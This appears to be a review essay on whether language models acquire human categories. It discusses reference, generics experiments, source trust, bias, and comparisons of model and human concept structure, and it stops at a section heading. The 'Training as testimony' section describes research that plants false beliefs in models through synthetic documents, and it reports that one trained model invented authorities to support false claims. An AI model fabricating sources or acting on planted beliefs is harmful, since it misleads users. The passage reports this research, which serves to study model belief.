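A language model might treat all human categories as facts about the people who write, much as an astronomer who learns to write horoscopes would treat the category "Leo". She has to know which birthdays make someone a Leo and that Leos are supposed to be proud, and with practice she could predict an astrologer's next sentence. She has the category in some sense, but she wouldn't use it to choose a business partner.

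In pretraining, the model's success depends only on what people wrote. Suppose someone asks a model who ruled England before King John and it answers "Richard I". It may represent the fact that John succeeded Richard, or only the fact that people often write sentences such as "John succeeded Richard I". Both would give the right answer here, but they would give different answers where most writers are mistaken, because a pure predictor should repeat the mistake even if the rest of its training text contains enough evidence to correct it.

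The variety of the text makes this worry more serious. A model has to predict text by astrologers as well as astronomers, and by people who call a foetus a person as well as people who don't. If it adopted only one set of categories, it would make bad predictions about writers who use different ones, so it needs some way to represent which kinds of writers use which categories.

But a list of facts about speakers isn't enough, because writers keep describing new things. When a gardener finds a plant in her carrot bed that she can't identify, the model has no record of what gardeners say about it. To predict whether she will pull it up, the model has to sort the plant as she would, by considering where it is growing and what she wants from the bed. A learner that can do this for any plant and any garden can apply the category "weed", whatever other categories it uses. This seems closer to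 Levine's description of copying the mind's functions than to collecting facts about people.

An astronomer can tell whether any birthday makes someone a "Leo" without relying on that category. Similarly, a model's success at predicting people is evidence that it can use their categories when predicting them, but doesn't show which categories it would use for a task of its own.

### Can words mean anything to a learner that has only words?

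A more radical objection is that a text-only model has no category of dogs at all, because nothing connects its word "dog" to any dog. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated the problem with an octopus that listens in on a conversation between two people on land until it can use their words correctly. When it then has to find a coconut, it knows which words go with "coconut" but has never seen a coconut or anything else those words refer to. Bender and Koller conclude that no amount of skill at predicting text can supply meaning. Piantadosi and Hill describe the example in order to argue against it.

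Piantadosi and Hill reply that this objection assumes a word gets its meaning from the things it refers to. "Justice" and "wit" are meaningful, though nobody can point at what they refer to. People can also think about an aphid-sized accordion, or even a perpetual motion machine, which couldn't exist.

Even for an ordinary object such as a postage stamp, appearance matters very little. A country could make its stamps out of glass, or track them entirely online. Roughly, something is a postage stamp if you pay for it and attach it to a letter to have the letter delivered. The concept depends on its connections with payment, letters and delivery, so when credit cards arrived, people knew at once that they could buy stamps with them. Philosophers call these connections the concept's conceptual role. Text is full of such connections, so a model could learn a good part of the role from it.

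Conceptual role also affects which groupings seem sensible. Piantadosi and Hill repeat an example from the psychologists Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin in which a category contains prime numbers and apples. It seems arbitrary until you hear about Wilma, a number theorist who grew up on an apple farm. Then it makes sense as the category of things to talk about with her, even though nothing about the numbers or the apples has changed.

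This reply works better for stamps and promises than for coconuts. The octopus may know that coconuts grow on palms and contain a sweet liquid, but it still can't pick one out. Piantadosi and Hill accept that it lacks something, but they treat reference as one part of a concept's role, important for some concepts and not for others. They compare the octopus with people who don't know that water is H₂O. They also cite a finding that models need only a few examples connecting words to the world before they can connect the rest. If that holds generally, the octopus already has most of what it needs to identify things and lacks only a few such examples.

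Another reply is that reference matters, but the octopus doesn't have to recognise a coconut to refer to one, just as Putnam didn't have to recognise elms to refer to them. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued in 2024 that a language model's words could refer as Putnam's did, through a speech community. People wrote the sentences in the model's training text, and they used "elm" to refer to elms.

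Putnam intended to use the word as other people do, and it is doubtful whether a model intends anything. Some philosophers don't require an intention, and count a speaker as deferring if it is disposed to change its use of a word when better-informed speakers correct it. A chatbot that calls a line of marker pen on someone's arm a tattoo meets this condition if it stops doing so when the user explains that a tattoo is under the skin. Pretraining also corrects a model's use of a word towards other people's, though without explanation.

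Other people's reports could also connect a speaker's word to things she can't detect herself. Someone who can't recognise a curlew may know one is nearby because her friend always mentions it. On some theories, that is enough for her thought to be about curlews, since it reliably occurs when they are around. A medical chatbot has never had a headache, but users tell it when they have one, so one of its internal states could track headaches in the same way.

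Some philosophers would not extend this to a model that has only been pretrained. Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan developed the view that what a part of a system represents depends on that part's function. A chatbot that assesses patients needs accurate information about rashes to recommend the right treatment. A system whose only function is to continue text succeeds if it produces a likely next word, whether or not anyone has a rash, so on this view it represents only the word "rash", not the condition.

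If so, a model could start to represent rashes halfway through its development, when post-training begins to depend on success at tasks. That would be odd if the weights involved hardly change. The result also depends on what pretraining is for, and developers now usually pretrain a model to build an assistant from it.

The dispute over whether a model's words refer to anything matters less to the inheritance of categories than it may seem. Like Burge's patient, a model could refer to arthritis and still sort cases badly. And if Bender and Koller are right that the model's words refer to nothing, it could still sort descriptions of patients as a doctor would. Anyone who relies on the model needs to know how it sorts and reasons, and they can't learn that from a theory of reference.

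### Human categories, or only human categories

The five-step argument supports the claim that a text-trained model can represent human categories, at least those that often affect what people write. It doesn't follow that the model has only human categories, and neither Lupyan and colleagues nor Rothschild argues that it does.

The training that leads a model to human categories should also lead it to others, because it rewards any grouping that improves prediction, whether or not a person has ever thought of it. For example, writers from one region may use small words such as "of" and "upon" slightly more often than writers from another. Even if nobody in either region has noticed, a learner that groups passages by this habit will predict both sets of writers better. To predict people well, a model may therefore need categories of people and texts that the people themselves lack.

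*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay about future AI systems with general abilities, accepts as partly correct the idea that learning a language automatically means acquiring its ontology, the kinds of things its concepts divide the world into. But it also gives reasons to expect unfamiliar concepts. There may be many ways to divide up the world, and people chose theirs partly because of their needs and the structure of their brains. Other concepts may be more useful for difficult tasks, or closer to how the world really is.

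These reasons apply more strongly to some categories than to others. According to the essay, concepts such as "dog" and "table" will probably stay much as they are, because the best way to predict what people will call a dog is probably to use the features that people use. Physics is different because people have already replaced most of the ancient Greeks' concepts, and a more capable system might replace ours.

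The essay's other example is the pawn in chess. Someone who had never heard of chess could study the piece of wood for years and have no reason to invent the category "pawn", but a chess player would find the category hard to do without. Pretraining gives a model one game to play, which is predicting what people write, and human categories are useful for playing it. Reinforcement learning on tasks gives the model other games.

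## Which sentences in the training text teach a language model a category?

Pretraining text contains every kind of sentence that teaches people about categories: generics such as "birds fly", remarks about particular birds, and statements about exceptions such as penguins. Nobody can list all the sentences a child has heard, but some developers publish a model's whole training text, so researchers can look up what it contained about a category and compare that with what the model learned. Researchers can also write the sentences themselves and train a new model on them.

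Mun, Sap and Elazar (2026) did both in *LECAT*. They wanted to know whether models use categories flexibly. Someone who knows that airplanes are fast will expect a red airplane to be fast, but not one with a broken engine.

### Airplanes with broken engines

The study uses 199 pairs of a category and a feature. Of these, 100 came from earlier research with people and include both plain facts (lemons are yellow) and stereotypes about nationalities and genders. The other 99 use features that the models themselves readily produced. Each pair appears in five kinds of sentence:

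- bare: "Airplanes are fast."
- with a strengthening detail: "Airplanes with strong engines are fast."
- with an irrelevant detail: "Red airplanes are fast."
- with a weakening detail: "Airplanes with broken engines are fast."
- with a contradiction: "Slow airplanes are fast."

A model that uses the category flexibly should score "fast" highest after the strengthening detail and second highest after the bare category. The irrelevant detail should make little difference, the weakening detail should lower the score, and the contradiction should lower it most.

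The score compares the probability of the feature with that of the model's most probable next word. Suppose that after "Airplanes are" a model gives "fast" a probability of 10% and the most probable word 20%. The score is ln(0.10/0.20), or about −0.7. If "fast" drops to 1% after "Airplanes with broken engines are" and the top probability stays at 20%, the score is ln(0.01/0.20), or about −3.0. The model has then ranked these two sentences correctly. Random guessing would get about half of such comparisons right.

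Mun and colleagues tested ten models from the Pythia family, with 14 million to 12 billion weights, and two from the OLMo 3 family, with 7 and 32 billion. The smallest Pythia model scored the strengthened sentence above the bare one for 81.9% of the pairs. The share fell to about chance in the largest models (51.3% for a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights and 49.7% for the larger OLMo 3). Models of every size were near chance at scoring irrelevant details above weakening ones, and they scored weakening details above contradictions only 10 to 24% of the time.

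Larger models did better on one comparison, scoring the bare sentence at least about as high as the one with an irrelevant detail for up to 95.5% of the pairs, compared with 71.4% for the smallest model. However, a model that had memorised "airplanes are fast" but couldn't extend it to red airplanes would also pass this test. Mun and colleagues suspect that a strengthening detail no longer raises the score because larger models memorise the bare statement more strongly.

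Word association could explain much of the rest. A score of 10 to 24% is lower than guessing would produce, so something must be pushing the models towards the contradiction. "Slow" and "fast" often occur together, and in one test sentence, "Unintelligent pigs are intelligent", the first word contains the last. A tiny model could pass the strengthening test the same way, since people also mention engines and speed together. If so, the fall from 81.9% doesn't show that the models lost understanding, because the small ones may never have had any.

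Some of the sentences are also poor tests. "Pigs under red lights are pink" is meant to weaken the link between pigs and pink, and "Toy pigs are intelligent" is hardly more sensible than "Unintelligent pigs are intelligent". The study has no human scores on the same sentences, so we can't tell how far the models fall short of people.

To find out which sentences in the training text might be responsible, the researchers sampled up to 4,000 excerpts for each pair and had another language model sort them by type. An excerpt in which a hunter regrets shooting "such a small moose", for example, describes an exception to "moose are large". Results were slightly better for a pair when more of its excerpts gave a context that strengthened the feature, and slightly worse when more of them repeated the bare statement or described exceptions.

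These correlations are weak, and only two were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. One was for strengthening contexts in the larger OLMo 3 (r = 0.16). The other was for how much more often than chance the category and feature occur together, in the largest Pythia model (r = 0.13). The stronger one accounts for less than 3% of the variation between pairs. According to the paper's abstract, rule-like repetition diminishes flexible learning, but none of the correlations for repetition was significant.

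"Blueberries are rich in antioxidants" was among the pairs the models handled worst, and 67% of its excerpts were plain repetition, compared with a median of 0.7%. This extreme case is suggestive, but blueberries differ from other categories in many ways besides how people write about them.

### Teaching a small model about valins

To separate these influences, Mun and colleagues trained small models from scratch, each with 68 million weights, on simple children's stories. About one story in a hundred was about an invented category. The models learned either that valins, a kind of people, are poor, or that pezzdens, a kind of vehicle, are fast. The researchers removed the words "poor" and "fast" from the other stories, so a model could learn the feature only from stories about the category.

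The stories differed in how they conveyed the feature. Repetition stories contained the statement "valins are poor" two or three times. Instance stories described several valins who differed in other ways but were all poor. Exception stories described a valin who wasn't poor, without explaining why. In the context-dependent stories, a flood made valins poor or a prize made them rich. Two further models were trained on a mixture of all these stories, either shuffled or in order from easy to hard.

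The table gives the share of comparisons that came out in the expected order.

| Stories about the category | All four comparisons | Bare sentence at least as high as one with an irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled mixture | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Mixture, easy to hard | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Context-dependent | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| Repetition | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| Instances | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Exceptions | about 0.41 | 0.17 |

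The shuffled mixture did best, with an average of 0.51. That is roughly what guessing would give, but the models weren't guessing. Whatever they read, they scored irrelevant details above weakening ones at least 86% of the time and weakening details above contradictions at most 13% of the time. The average obscures these opposite results, so the separate comparisons are more useful for seeing what each kind of story does.

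Repetition produced a strong default that context hardly affected. A model that had read only "valins are poor" almost never scored "poor" higher after "The valins with no money are" than after "The valins are" (0.03). Its 0.90 in the table is less impressive than it looks, because the model may have tied the word to that exact sentence.

Instances made the model somewhat more responsive to a strengthening detail (0.29), and context-dependent stories made it much more responsive (0.62). But the context-dependent stories left a weaker default, which makes sense, since half of them were about valins who weren't poor.

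The model trained only on exceptions did worst. Mun and colleagues describe exceptions as largely erasing the default, but this model had never learned the default. The instructions for the exception stories ruled out any mention that valins are usually poor, so the stories described only valins who weren't. Children, by contrast, usually already know that birds fly when they learn about penguins. A fairer test would add exceptions to a model that already has the default, and the mixtures do this only in combination with everything else.

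Given the opening "Once upon a time, there was a valin", the model trained on repetition wrote about a valin who was poor, while the model trained on the ordered mixture wrote about Nira, who was not poor and had a shiny car. Both models still completed "The valins are" with "poor", so the second had apparently learned a generic that tolerates exceptions.

The experiment is better evidence of cause than the correlations, but it's small. It uses two invented pairs and a handful of test sentences, and its models are hundreds of times smaller than the larger OLMo 3. The margins of error describe how much the scores varied late in training, not how much they would vary with another model or category. The mixtures also seem to have contained more distinct stories, which the models read once instead of four times, so the benefit may come partly from having more stories rather than more kinds of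 stories.

People who heard 16 generics about Zarpies changed their view of the whole group. These models needed thousands of stories, but they were learning English at the same time and started with no information about what generics are for. A model already trained on English might learn more from a single sentence.

### All bears, bears and some bears

In 2002 Susan Gelman and her colleagues told adults and four-year-olds that "all bears", "bears" or "some bears" had an unfamiliar property, and then asked whether a particular bear had it. Both groups were most willing to say yes after "all bears", less willing after the generic "bears", and least willing after "some bears". *Bears, all bears, and some bears* (Padmanabhan, Song and Misra, 2026) repeats the experiment with models that take in both pictures and text.

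Each of the ten models first had to show that it had the basic skills the task requires. It had to recognise the animals and objects in the pictures, and answer questions such as whether all the blocks on a table were red. Many of the models tended to answer no even when every block was red. Only two, both from Alibaba's Qwen3-VL family, were reliable enough to continue.

These two models then answered questions about 50 kinds of living thing and 50 kinds of object. One question was whether a particular bear has the T9 hormone, given that "all bears", "bears" or "some bears" have it. The properties were invented, so the models couldn't have read the answers. Both models gave "yes" the highest probability after "all", then after the generic "bears", then after "some", as people do. This held with and without pictures. Generics had less effect for objects than for animals, perhaps because people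 mostly use them to talk about animals.

The models might have been reacting to the word "all" rather than its meaning. To check, Padmanabhan and colleagues added "every bear", "certain bears" and "a bear is daxable", and examined the internal activity that each sentence produced in the larger model. In the early layers, the sentences weren't grouped by meaning. By the middle layers, "every" was close to "all", "certain" was close to "some", and the two forms of generic were close to each other. The researchers didn't test whether altering this activity changed the answers, so they can't say that the model uses the grouping when it answers.

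Earlier research mostly tested how older models handled generics and their exceptions, or compared generics with quantified statements. The bear experiment adds evidence that a trained model draws graded conclusions from the three forms. But it covers only part of what generics do for people. A model could pass by treating "bears" as meaning something between "some" and "all", without taking the sentence as a sign that bears are a kind worth generalising about. A version of the Zarpie experiment could test whether generics about eating flowers also make a model expect Zarpies to share quite different habits.

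### Training as testimony

In the bear experiment, the model only had to answer on the assumption that bears had the hormone. A model can do that without taking the claim to be true, just as a student can answer a question that begins "suppose that pigs fly". Researchers test whether a model takes the claims in its training text to be true by training it on claims they know to be false.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, did this with 24 false claims, mostly using a model with 70 billion weights. For each claim, another model wrote 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, set in a world where the claim was true. Several claims were generics, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F).

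After training, the model used the false temperature when it wrote software for an oven, and the claim affected its answers about safety in commercial kitchens. Telling it that it had just learned something false and should answer from first principles made little difference for most claims. It also kept its position when another model argued against it. A model given the claim only in its instructions also acted on it, but often gave it up when challenged.

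The training's success depended heavily on how plausible the claim was. It worked well for claims about recent events and for technical claims, such as one about how Roman concrete repairs itself, but less well for claims that contradict basic science. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Children similarly accept that a cat-like animal is a dog more readily than that a rock is soap.

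Slocum and colleagues also found that varied documents changed the model's wider reasoning more than paraphrases of a single description did. This fits the experiment with valins, in which mixed stories had an advantage over repetition. But they didn't compare generic with specific wording, so we can't tell from their results whether "cakes bake at 450°F" teaches a model more than a thousand recipes for particular cakes would.

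The difference between supposing and believing may depend on training. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained a model to treat any claim inside a special tag as something it already knew. They trained it on documents about thousands of false claims, with each claim inside the tag, and then tested it on new claims. The original model almost always mentioned the source of a tagged claim when it went along with it. On simple questions, it used the claim without mentioning the source only 9% of the time. This rose to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after 10,000, or roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in the number of claims.

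The trained model even invented authorities to support the claim, and words such as "false" no longer showed up in its internal activity. But it abandoned the claim more readily when challenged than a model trained on documents about that one claim. The claims it was trained on were also labeled as facts, which sentences in ordinary training text rarely are.

### Does it matter who wrote the sentence?

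Four-year-olds learn new names from people who have named familiar things correctly. In pretraining, nobody tells a model whether to trust an encyclopaedia or an anonymous message board. The model could still learn to tell reliable sources from unreliable ones, since reliable sources are more useful for predicting other text.

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) tested this with made-up names for famous people. In the first stage of training, the model read statements matching names to people, such as "xyz" to Cleopatra, along with questions and answers such as "What did xyz do? Queen." Each statement began with one of two random strings, which served as its source. Statements from one source always agreed with the answers, and statements from the other never did.

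In the second stage, the model read new statements from both sources, without any questions or answers. It then did better on questions about the names that the reliable source had introduced. Nothing in the second stage rewarded this, so the first stage must have changed how the model learned from new text. The effect became noticeable in models with about one billion weights and was stronger in larger ones.

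But the effect was small, and the researchers have no settled explanation for it. One especially puzzling result is that, when asked directly who a name stood for, the model did better with names from a source it had never seen than with names from the reliable one. The researchers also used artificial data in which a short marker identified every source. Ordinary text seldom has such a marker, and real sources are right about some subjects and wrong about others.

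More recent evidence concerns claims that a model reads in its prompt. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) reports that when two sources conflict, models favour the one that seems more credible, even when they can choose not to answer. But their stated preferences differ considerably from the ones they act on. None of this shows that a model in pretraining learns more from a botanist's sentence about lilies than from a gardener's. For categories, it isn't obvious that it should, since the gardener is a good source on what gardeners call a lily.

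### What a nurse is and what nurses are like

Even a learner that read only accurate sentences would have to work out which ones define a category and which only describe its members. Resnik (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, points out that text doesn't mark the difference. He gives three statements about nurses in the United States: they work in healthcare, they are likely to wear blue clothing at work, and they are likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion.

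The first belongs to the meaning of "nurse". The other two just happen to be true at present. It's fine to guess from someone's blue work clothes that she is a nurse, but it would be offensive to assume it of a woman at a party because she is wearing a dress. According to Resnik, a language model can't distinguish these three kinds of fact, because it only has information about which words occur together. "Nurse" occurs often with both "hospital" and "she", and the counts don't show that only "hospital" has anything to do with what a nurse is.

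He therefore thinks that harmful bias is unavoidable in models of the current design, and that post-training can't remove it. Developers deliberately limit how much post-training changes a model, because the model would otherwise lose much of what it had learned. He cites a study in which models described African Americans in positive terms but still showed prejudice against people who wrote in African American dialect. He suggests building models that represent a word's stable meaning separately from what it conveys in a particular context.

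Text reflects the difference between what a nurse is and what nurses are usually like, so a model could learn it. People write "male nurse" and "he's a nurse", but hardly anyone writes about a nurse who has nothing to do with healthcare. People also argue about whether nursing should be seen as women's work, and complain when someone at a party mistakes them for a nurse.

Resnik accepts most of this reply's premises. He expects a good language model to capture important parts of what lies behind people's writing, and he explains its stereotypes that way. But people also know that a nurse can be a man. It's hard to see why a model would learn the stereotype but not this knowledge, unless the knowledge affects what people write much less often. That may be true, but it would be a matter of degree and not a consequence of learning from text as such.

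Resnik accepts that he has no proof that models lack the distinction. He asks for evidence beyond a model's own account, because a model can describe a distinction without using it in its other answers. Existing experiments bear on this only indirectly. In the study by Mun and colleagues, "Japanese people are hardworking" was among the three worst pairs in both families of models, so context didn't affect this stereotype as it should have. Resnik would predict this result. But the models did just as badly with blueberries and antioxidants, and they did well with "scissors are dangerous", which isn't part of the definition of scissors either. The models' difficulty doesn't seem to depend on whether a fact is part of a definition.

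A more direct test would be to train a model on false documents. Researchers could train one copy on documents in which most nurses are men, and another on documents in which nurses repair roofs and never treat patients. Both claims contradict the model's original training text. If the model represents working in healthcare as part of what a nurse is, the first copy should keep using "nurse" for the same job, while the second should either fail to adopt the claim or treat "nurse" as a word with a new meaning. If the model has only a list of traits associated with "nurse", both copies should revise the list. The original model would have to assign the two claims about the same probability, because Slocum and colleagues found that it is harder to train models to adopt implausible claims, whether or not those claims concern a definition.

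## How closely do language models' categories match people's?

Many of the tasks psychologists use to measure people's categories need only words, so researchers can give a language model the same tasks and compare its results with people's. Most of these comparisons concern application and structure, the first two levels of inheritance. Some papers conclude that models have human-like concepts, and others that models organise concepts in a fundamentally different way. These conclusions often differ because the papers measured different things.

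### Four measures and an example

The simplest measure is category membership, which tests whether a model applies categories to the same things people do. A researcher asks the model whether a squash is a fruit, or which of several categories the squash belongs to, and counts how often its answers match people's.

The other measures test structure. In a study that the psychologist Eleanor Rosch published in 1975, people rated an orange as a very good example of a fruit and a squash as a poorer one. To compare a model's typicality ratings with people's, a researcher ranks the items by each set of ratings and calculates the correlation between the two rankings. The correlation is 1 if the order is the same and 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

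In an odd-one-out task, the participant sees three things and picks the one least like the other two. The task requires no rating scale, and the third item provides a context for comparing the other two. People group a bat with a robin if the third item is a lawnmower, but perhaps not if it is a penguin. Someone guessing at random would agree with another person a third of the time.

A researcher can also make a table of how similar each item is to every other, called a similarity matrix, once for people and once for the model, and then correlate the two. With three animals there are only three pairs. The numbers here are invented:

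| Pair | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Robin and penguin | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Robin and bat | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Penguin and bat | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The model agrees with people perfectly on which item is the odd one out, but only moderately when agreement is measured by correlation. The robin and the penguin are the most similar pair in both columns, so people and the model would both pick the bat. For the correlation, subtracting each column's average leaves 0.2, 0.1 and −0.3 for people, and 0.3, −0.2 and −0.1 for the model. Multiplying these row by row and adding the results gives 0.06 − 0.02 + 0.03 = 0.07. With differences of this size, the sum could be at most 0.14, so the correlation is 0.07/0.14 = 0.5.

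People's numbers come from their answers, while a model's can come from its answers or from its vectors, the lists of numbers with which it represents words internally. To get the similarity of two items, a researcher can multiply the matching numbers in their vectors and add up the products, as *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* does for pictures. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but suppose the vector for "robin" is just (0.8, 0.2), for "penguin" (1, 0) and for "bat" (0.4, −0.1). The similarity of the robin and the bat is then 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × (−0.1) = 0.3, as in the table, and the other two pairs also match it.

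Any score needs a human benchmark, because people disagree with one another. Two individuals often make different odd-one-out choices, so a model can't match everyone. The averages of two large groups are much more alike, so if a model falls well short of that level of agreement, differences between individuals explain less of the gap.

### Everyday objects

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (2024), Du, Fu and colleagues asked two early models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, to pick the odd one out of three objects. GPT-3.5 received each object's name and a short description, and Gemini received pictures. The full set of 1,854 objects contains about 1.06 billion possible triplets. Each model judged 4.7 million of them, the same ones that 12,340 people had judged in an earlier study.

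A program then looked for a small set of dimensions that would explain the choices. It gave each object a weight of zero or more on each dimension, treated two objects as similar if they had high weights on the same dimensions, and adjusted the weights until they predicted the choices well. Most of an almond's weight was on a food dimension, and most of a satellite's was on dimensions for electronics and flying. Du and colleagues kept 66 dimensions for each model because the earlier study had found 66 for people.

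Thirty-one of GPT-3.5's dimensions and 42 of Gemini's had a correlation above 0.4 with a human dimension. This is a lenient standard, since a correlation of 0.4 accounts for only 16% of the variation. The broad categories matched better. When the researchers used the dimensions to sort 1,112 of the objects into 18 large categories, they got 83% right with GPT-3.5's dimensions, 78% with Gemini's and 87% with people's. Guessing would have got about 10% right.

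The models' dimensions differed from people's in the details. The models had separate dimensions for vegetables, livestock, headwear and frozen treats, whereas people seemed to use broader ones such as food. The models also lacked people's dimensions for red, white, black and tubular things. Given the same three objects, a person might choose by colour and GPT-3.5 by whether the objects protect somebody.

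Some of this difference comes from the experiment, in which people saw a picture of a particular red object, whereas GPT-3.5 read a general description that might not mention the colour. Du and colleagues expect that descriptions of the actual pictures would bring the model's choices closer to people's. But Gemini saw the pictures and still had no dimension for red or black, although it had one for roundness.

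Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, tested Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion weights, a model trained only on text and without post-training. They used a reverse dictionary task, in which the model reads a description and supplies the word, such as "moon" for a round, glowing object in the night sky. After seeing 24 other descriptions paired with their words, the model gave exactly the expected word 89% of the time.

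The researchers also checked whether the model was only copying. They gave it a misleading example that paired a description with a random string instead of the right word, then asked it for the word that matched the same description. With no other examples, the model repeated the string. As they added correct examples about other things, it increasingly gave the right word instead of the string, so it must have inferred what kind of answer the task called for.

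They then took the vector that the model had formed from each description and compared these vectors with people's judgements in several ways:

- For pairs of words that people had rated for similarity, the correlation was 0.78, compared with 0.46 for an older method that gives each word a single fixed vector.
- For odd-one-out choices, the vectors predicted people's choices 52% of the time. The researchers estimate that disagreement between people limits any predictor to about 68%, so the model got a little over halfway from guessing to the limit.
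- For broad categories such as animals and food, the vectors put objects in the right one 91% of the time.
- For ratings of one feature within a category, such as how fast each animal is, the median correlation was 0.82 across 52 combinations of category and feature. The model did worst at rating clothes by age.

The model's odd-one-out choices differed most from people's when people had chosen by colour or texture, as in the study by Du and colleagues. Llama's vectors also captured these two properties least well, and people born blind knew least about colour.

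The definitions probably helped, because a dictionary definition usually begins with the thing's category ("a bird that", "a tool for"). A vector formed from the definition may therefore group things by category partly because the definition names the category. This is less of a worry for the ratings of speed or size, since a short definition may mention that a cheetah is fast but won't give a badger's rank among the other animals.

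### Good and bad examples

A model that groups both robins and penguins with birds may not represent robins as the better example. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested this using vectors from more than 40 models, with up to 72 billion weights, and 1,049 items in 34 categories from psychology experiments of the 1970s, including Rosch's. They couldn't include models such as GPT-5 and Claude because the developers don't release the vectors.

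To test membership, a program sorted each model's vectors into as many groups as there were human categories. The researchers then scored how well the groups matched the human categories, with 0 for the overlap expected by chance and 1 for a perfect match. The models reached about 0.55 at their best layer (one of the network's successive stages of processing). Size made little difference. BERT, an older model with 340 million weights that learns by filling in missing words, scored 0.60 and matched or beat models a hundred times larger.

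For typicality, the researchers measured how similar each item's vector was to the vector for its category, such as "robin" to "bird". These similarities correlated only weakly with people's ratings. The correlation was 0.38 for BERT and below 0.15 for most models of the kind used in chatbots.

That comparison used the fixed vectors a model starts from, before it processes the word. The layers that separated the categories best did even worse on typicality, so the fixed vectors aren't the only problem. But the test also assumes that a typical bird's vector should be close to the vector for the word "bird". A model could instead represent a robin as typical by placing it near many other birds, and this test might miss that. Shani and colleagues also never asked a model how good an example of a bird a penguin is.

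Shani and colleagues also argue that models compress their categories more than people do. They score a set of categories by adding its complexity to its distortion, and a lower total is better. Complexity is the amount of information that an item's group gives about which item it is. If eight animals are all in one group, knowing the group doesn't help identify the animal, so the complexity is 0 bits. With two groups of four it is 1 bit, and with every animal in its own group it is 3 bits. Distortion is how far items lie, on average, from the centre of their group. Having fewer groups lowers the complexity but usually raises the distortion. The groups formed from the models' vectors always had a lower total than the human categories.

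They conclude that models favour statistical efficiency, while people keep apparently inefficient categories because they are useful for flexible reasoning. The comparison is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the formula measures distortion by distances between vectors, and the program that formed the models' groups works by making those same distances small. Human categories would probably score worse even if the model's own concepts were organised just as people's are. The weak typicality correlations don't have this problem and are the more important result.

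### Too little variety

*Too Categorical to be Human* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about emotions by asking models questions instead of examining their vectors. It uses 270 everyday scenarios covering 15 emotions. Each scenario begins "Imagine that you recently" and ends by naming the emotion. People and models rated the situations on 17 scales, such as how pleasant they were and how much effort they required. Each of the 72 American participants rated 30 scenarios. The eight models included OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Luna, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash and Meta's Muse Glimmer, all from 2026.

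People and models arranged the emotions similarly overall. But each model gave more similar ratings to different cases of the same emotion than people did, and its ratings of different emotions were further apart. A program that used the ratings to tell two emotions apart succeeded about 76% of the time with people's ratings and 94 to 97% of the time with the models'. The two newest closed models, GPT 5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, differed most from people in this respect.

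The models were also more self-consistent than people. The researchers asked each participant which scales best distinguish a pair of emotions, then checked whether that participant's ratings of the two emotions differed on those scales. The correlation was up to 0.55 for models but only 0.06 for people. Evidently, either people can't report how they tell guilt from shame, or their ratings vary too much to match any report.

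Naming the emotion in the scenario could have encouraged stereotyped answers, so the researchers tried leaving the name out. The models' ratings became a little more varied but remained more categorical than people's. Telling a model to answer as someone of a particular nationality made almost no difference. Giving it a personality made its ratings more varied, but the personalities that added the most variety also moved its ratings further from people's in other ways.

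The version without names also tested how well the models applied emotion categories, because they had to work out which emotion each scenario described. On average, they chose an emotion other than the intended one 47% of the time. There is no human figure for comparison, and some of the errors may be due to ambiguous scenarios, since many situations could make somebody feel either guilt or shame.

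A human average of about four ratings per scenario is noisier than a model's answers, and noise makes emotions harder to tell apart. The researchers report that their results hold after they control for this noise. They also found that people differed from one another in stable ways, but each person rated only about two scenarios per emotion, too few to measure how varied guilt is for any one person. Each person's categories may be fairly sharp and look blurred when averaged because people set the boundaries in different places. A model would then differ more from a group than from an individual. That difference would still matter to anyone who wants a model to predict how different people will feel.

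### What comes to mind

Concepts such as justice have no typical colour or shape, so people give them meaning in other ways. Someone asked about art may think of a painting, a concert or a feeling of awe, as well as related words such as "creativity". *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) compared people's associations with those of 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4.

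In the first experiment, each model listed four properties or situations for each of 293 abstract nouns, following instructions psychologists had given people. Another model sorted the responses into four kinds: sensation and movement, feelings and inner states, social matters, and associations with other words. The researchers could then calculate each kind's share of the responses to each noun and correlate these shares with people's.

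The best model had an average correlation of 0.37 with people. The researchers estimate that two groups of people would correlate with each other at about 0.97. Models gave many more word associations than people and far fewer feelings and inner states. They mentioned sensations about as often as people did, but for different nouns. In a second experiment, with 236 other words and another sorting scheme, the best model scored 0.33, compared with 0.91 for people. Larger models did no better than smaller ones.

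The human benchmark is hard to reach because it compares group averages. One person who listed four properties per noun would score much lower, and ten runs of one model are not equivalent to a group of people. Still, erratic lists can't be the only reason for the models' low scores, because the models' results would then also differ from one another, and they matched one another much more closely than they matched people's. Sorting errors can't explain the gap either, since people who re-sorted some of the responses got almost the same correlations.

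Chlapanis and colleagues then had the same models directly rate how strongly each of 751 nouns relates to 14 things, including colour, taste, movement, emotion, morality and time. The best correlation with people's ratings rose to 0.76, against a human benchmark of 0.89, and larger models did better. So the models have much of the information about which words people connect with emotion or the senses, but it doesn't appear in their free descriptions of concepts.

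The properties that people or models list for a concept depend on how they tend to answer questions as well as on how they understand the concept. A chatbot has learned to give informative answers, so for "justice" it may list "fairness" rather than "the anger I felt when my brother got the bigger room". The low score therefore shows that models describe abstract concepts differently from people, but it is weaker evidence that they organise those concepts differently.

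### Smelling a flower and kicking a ball

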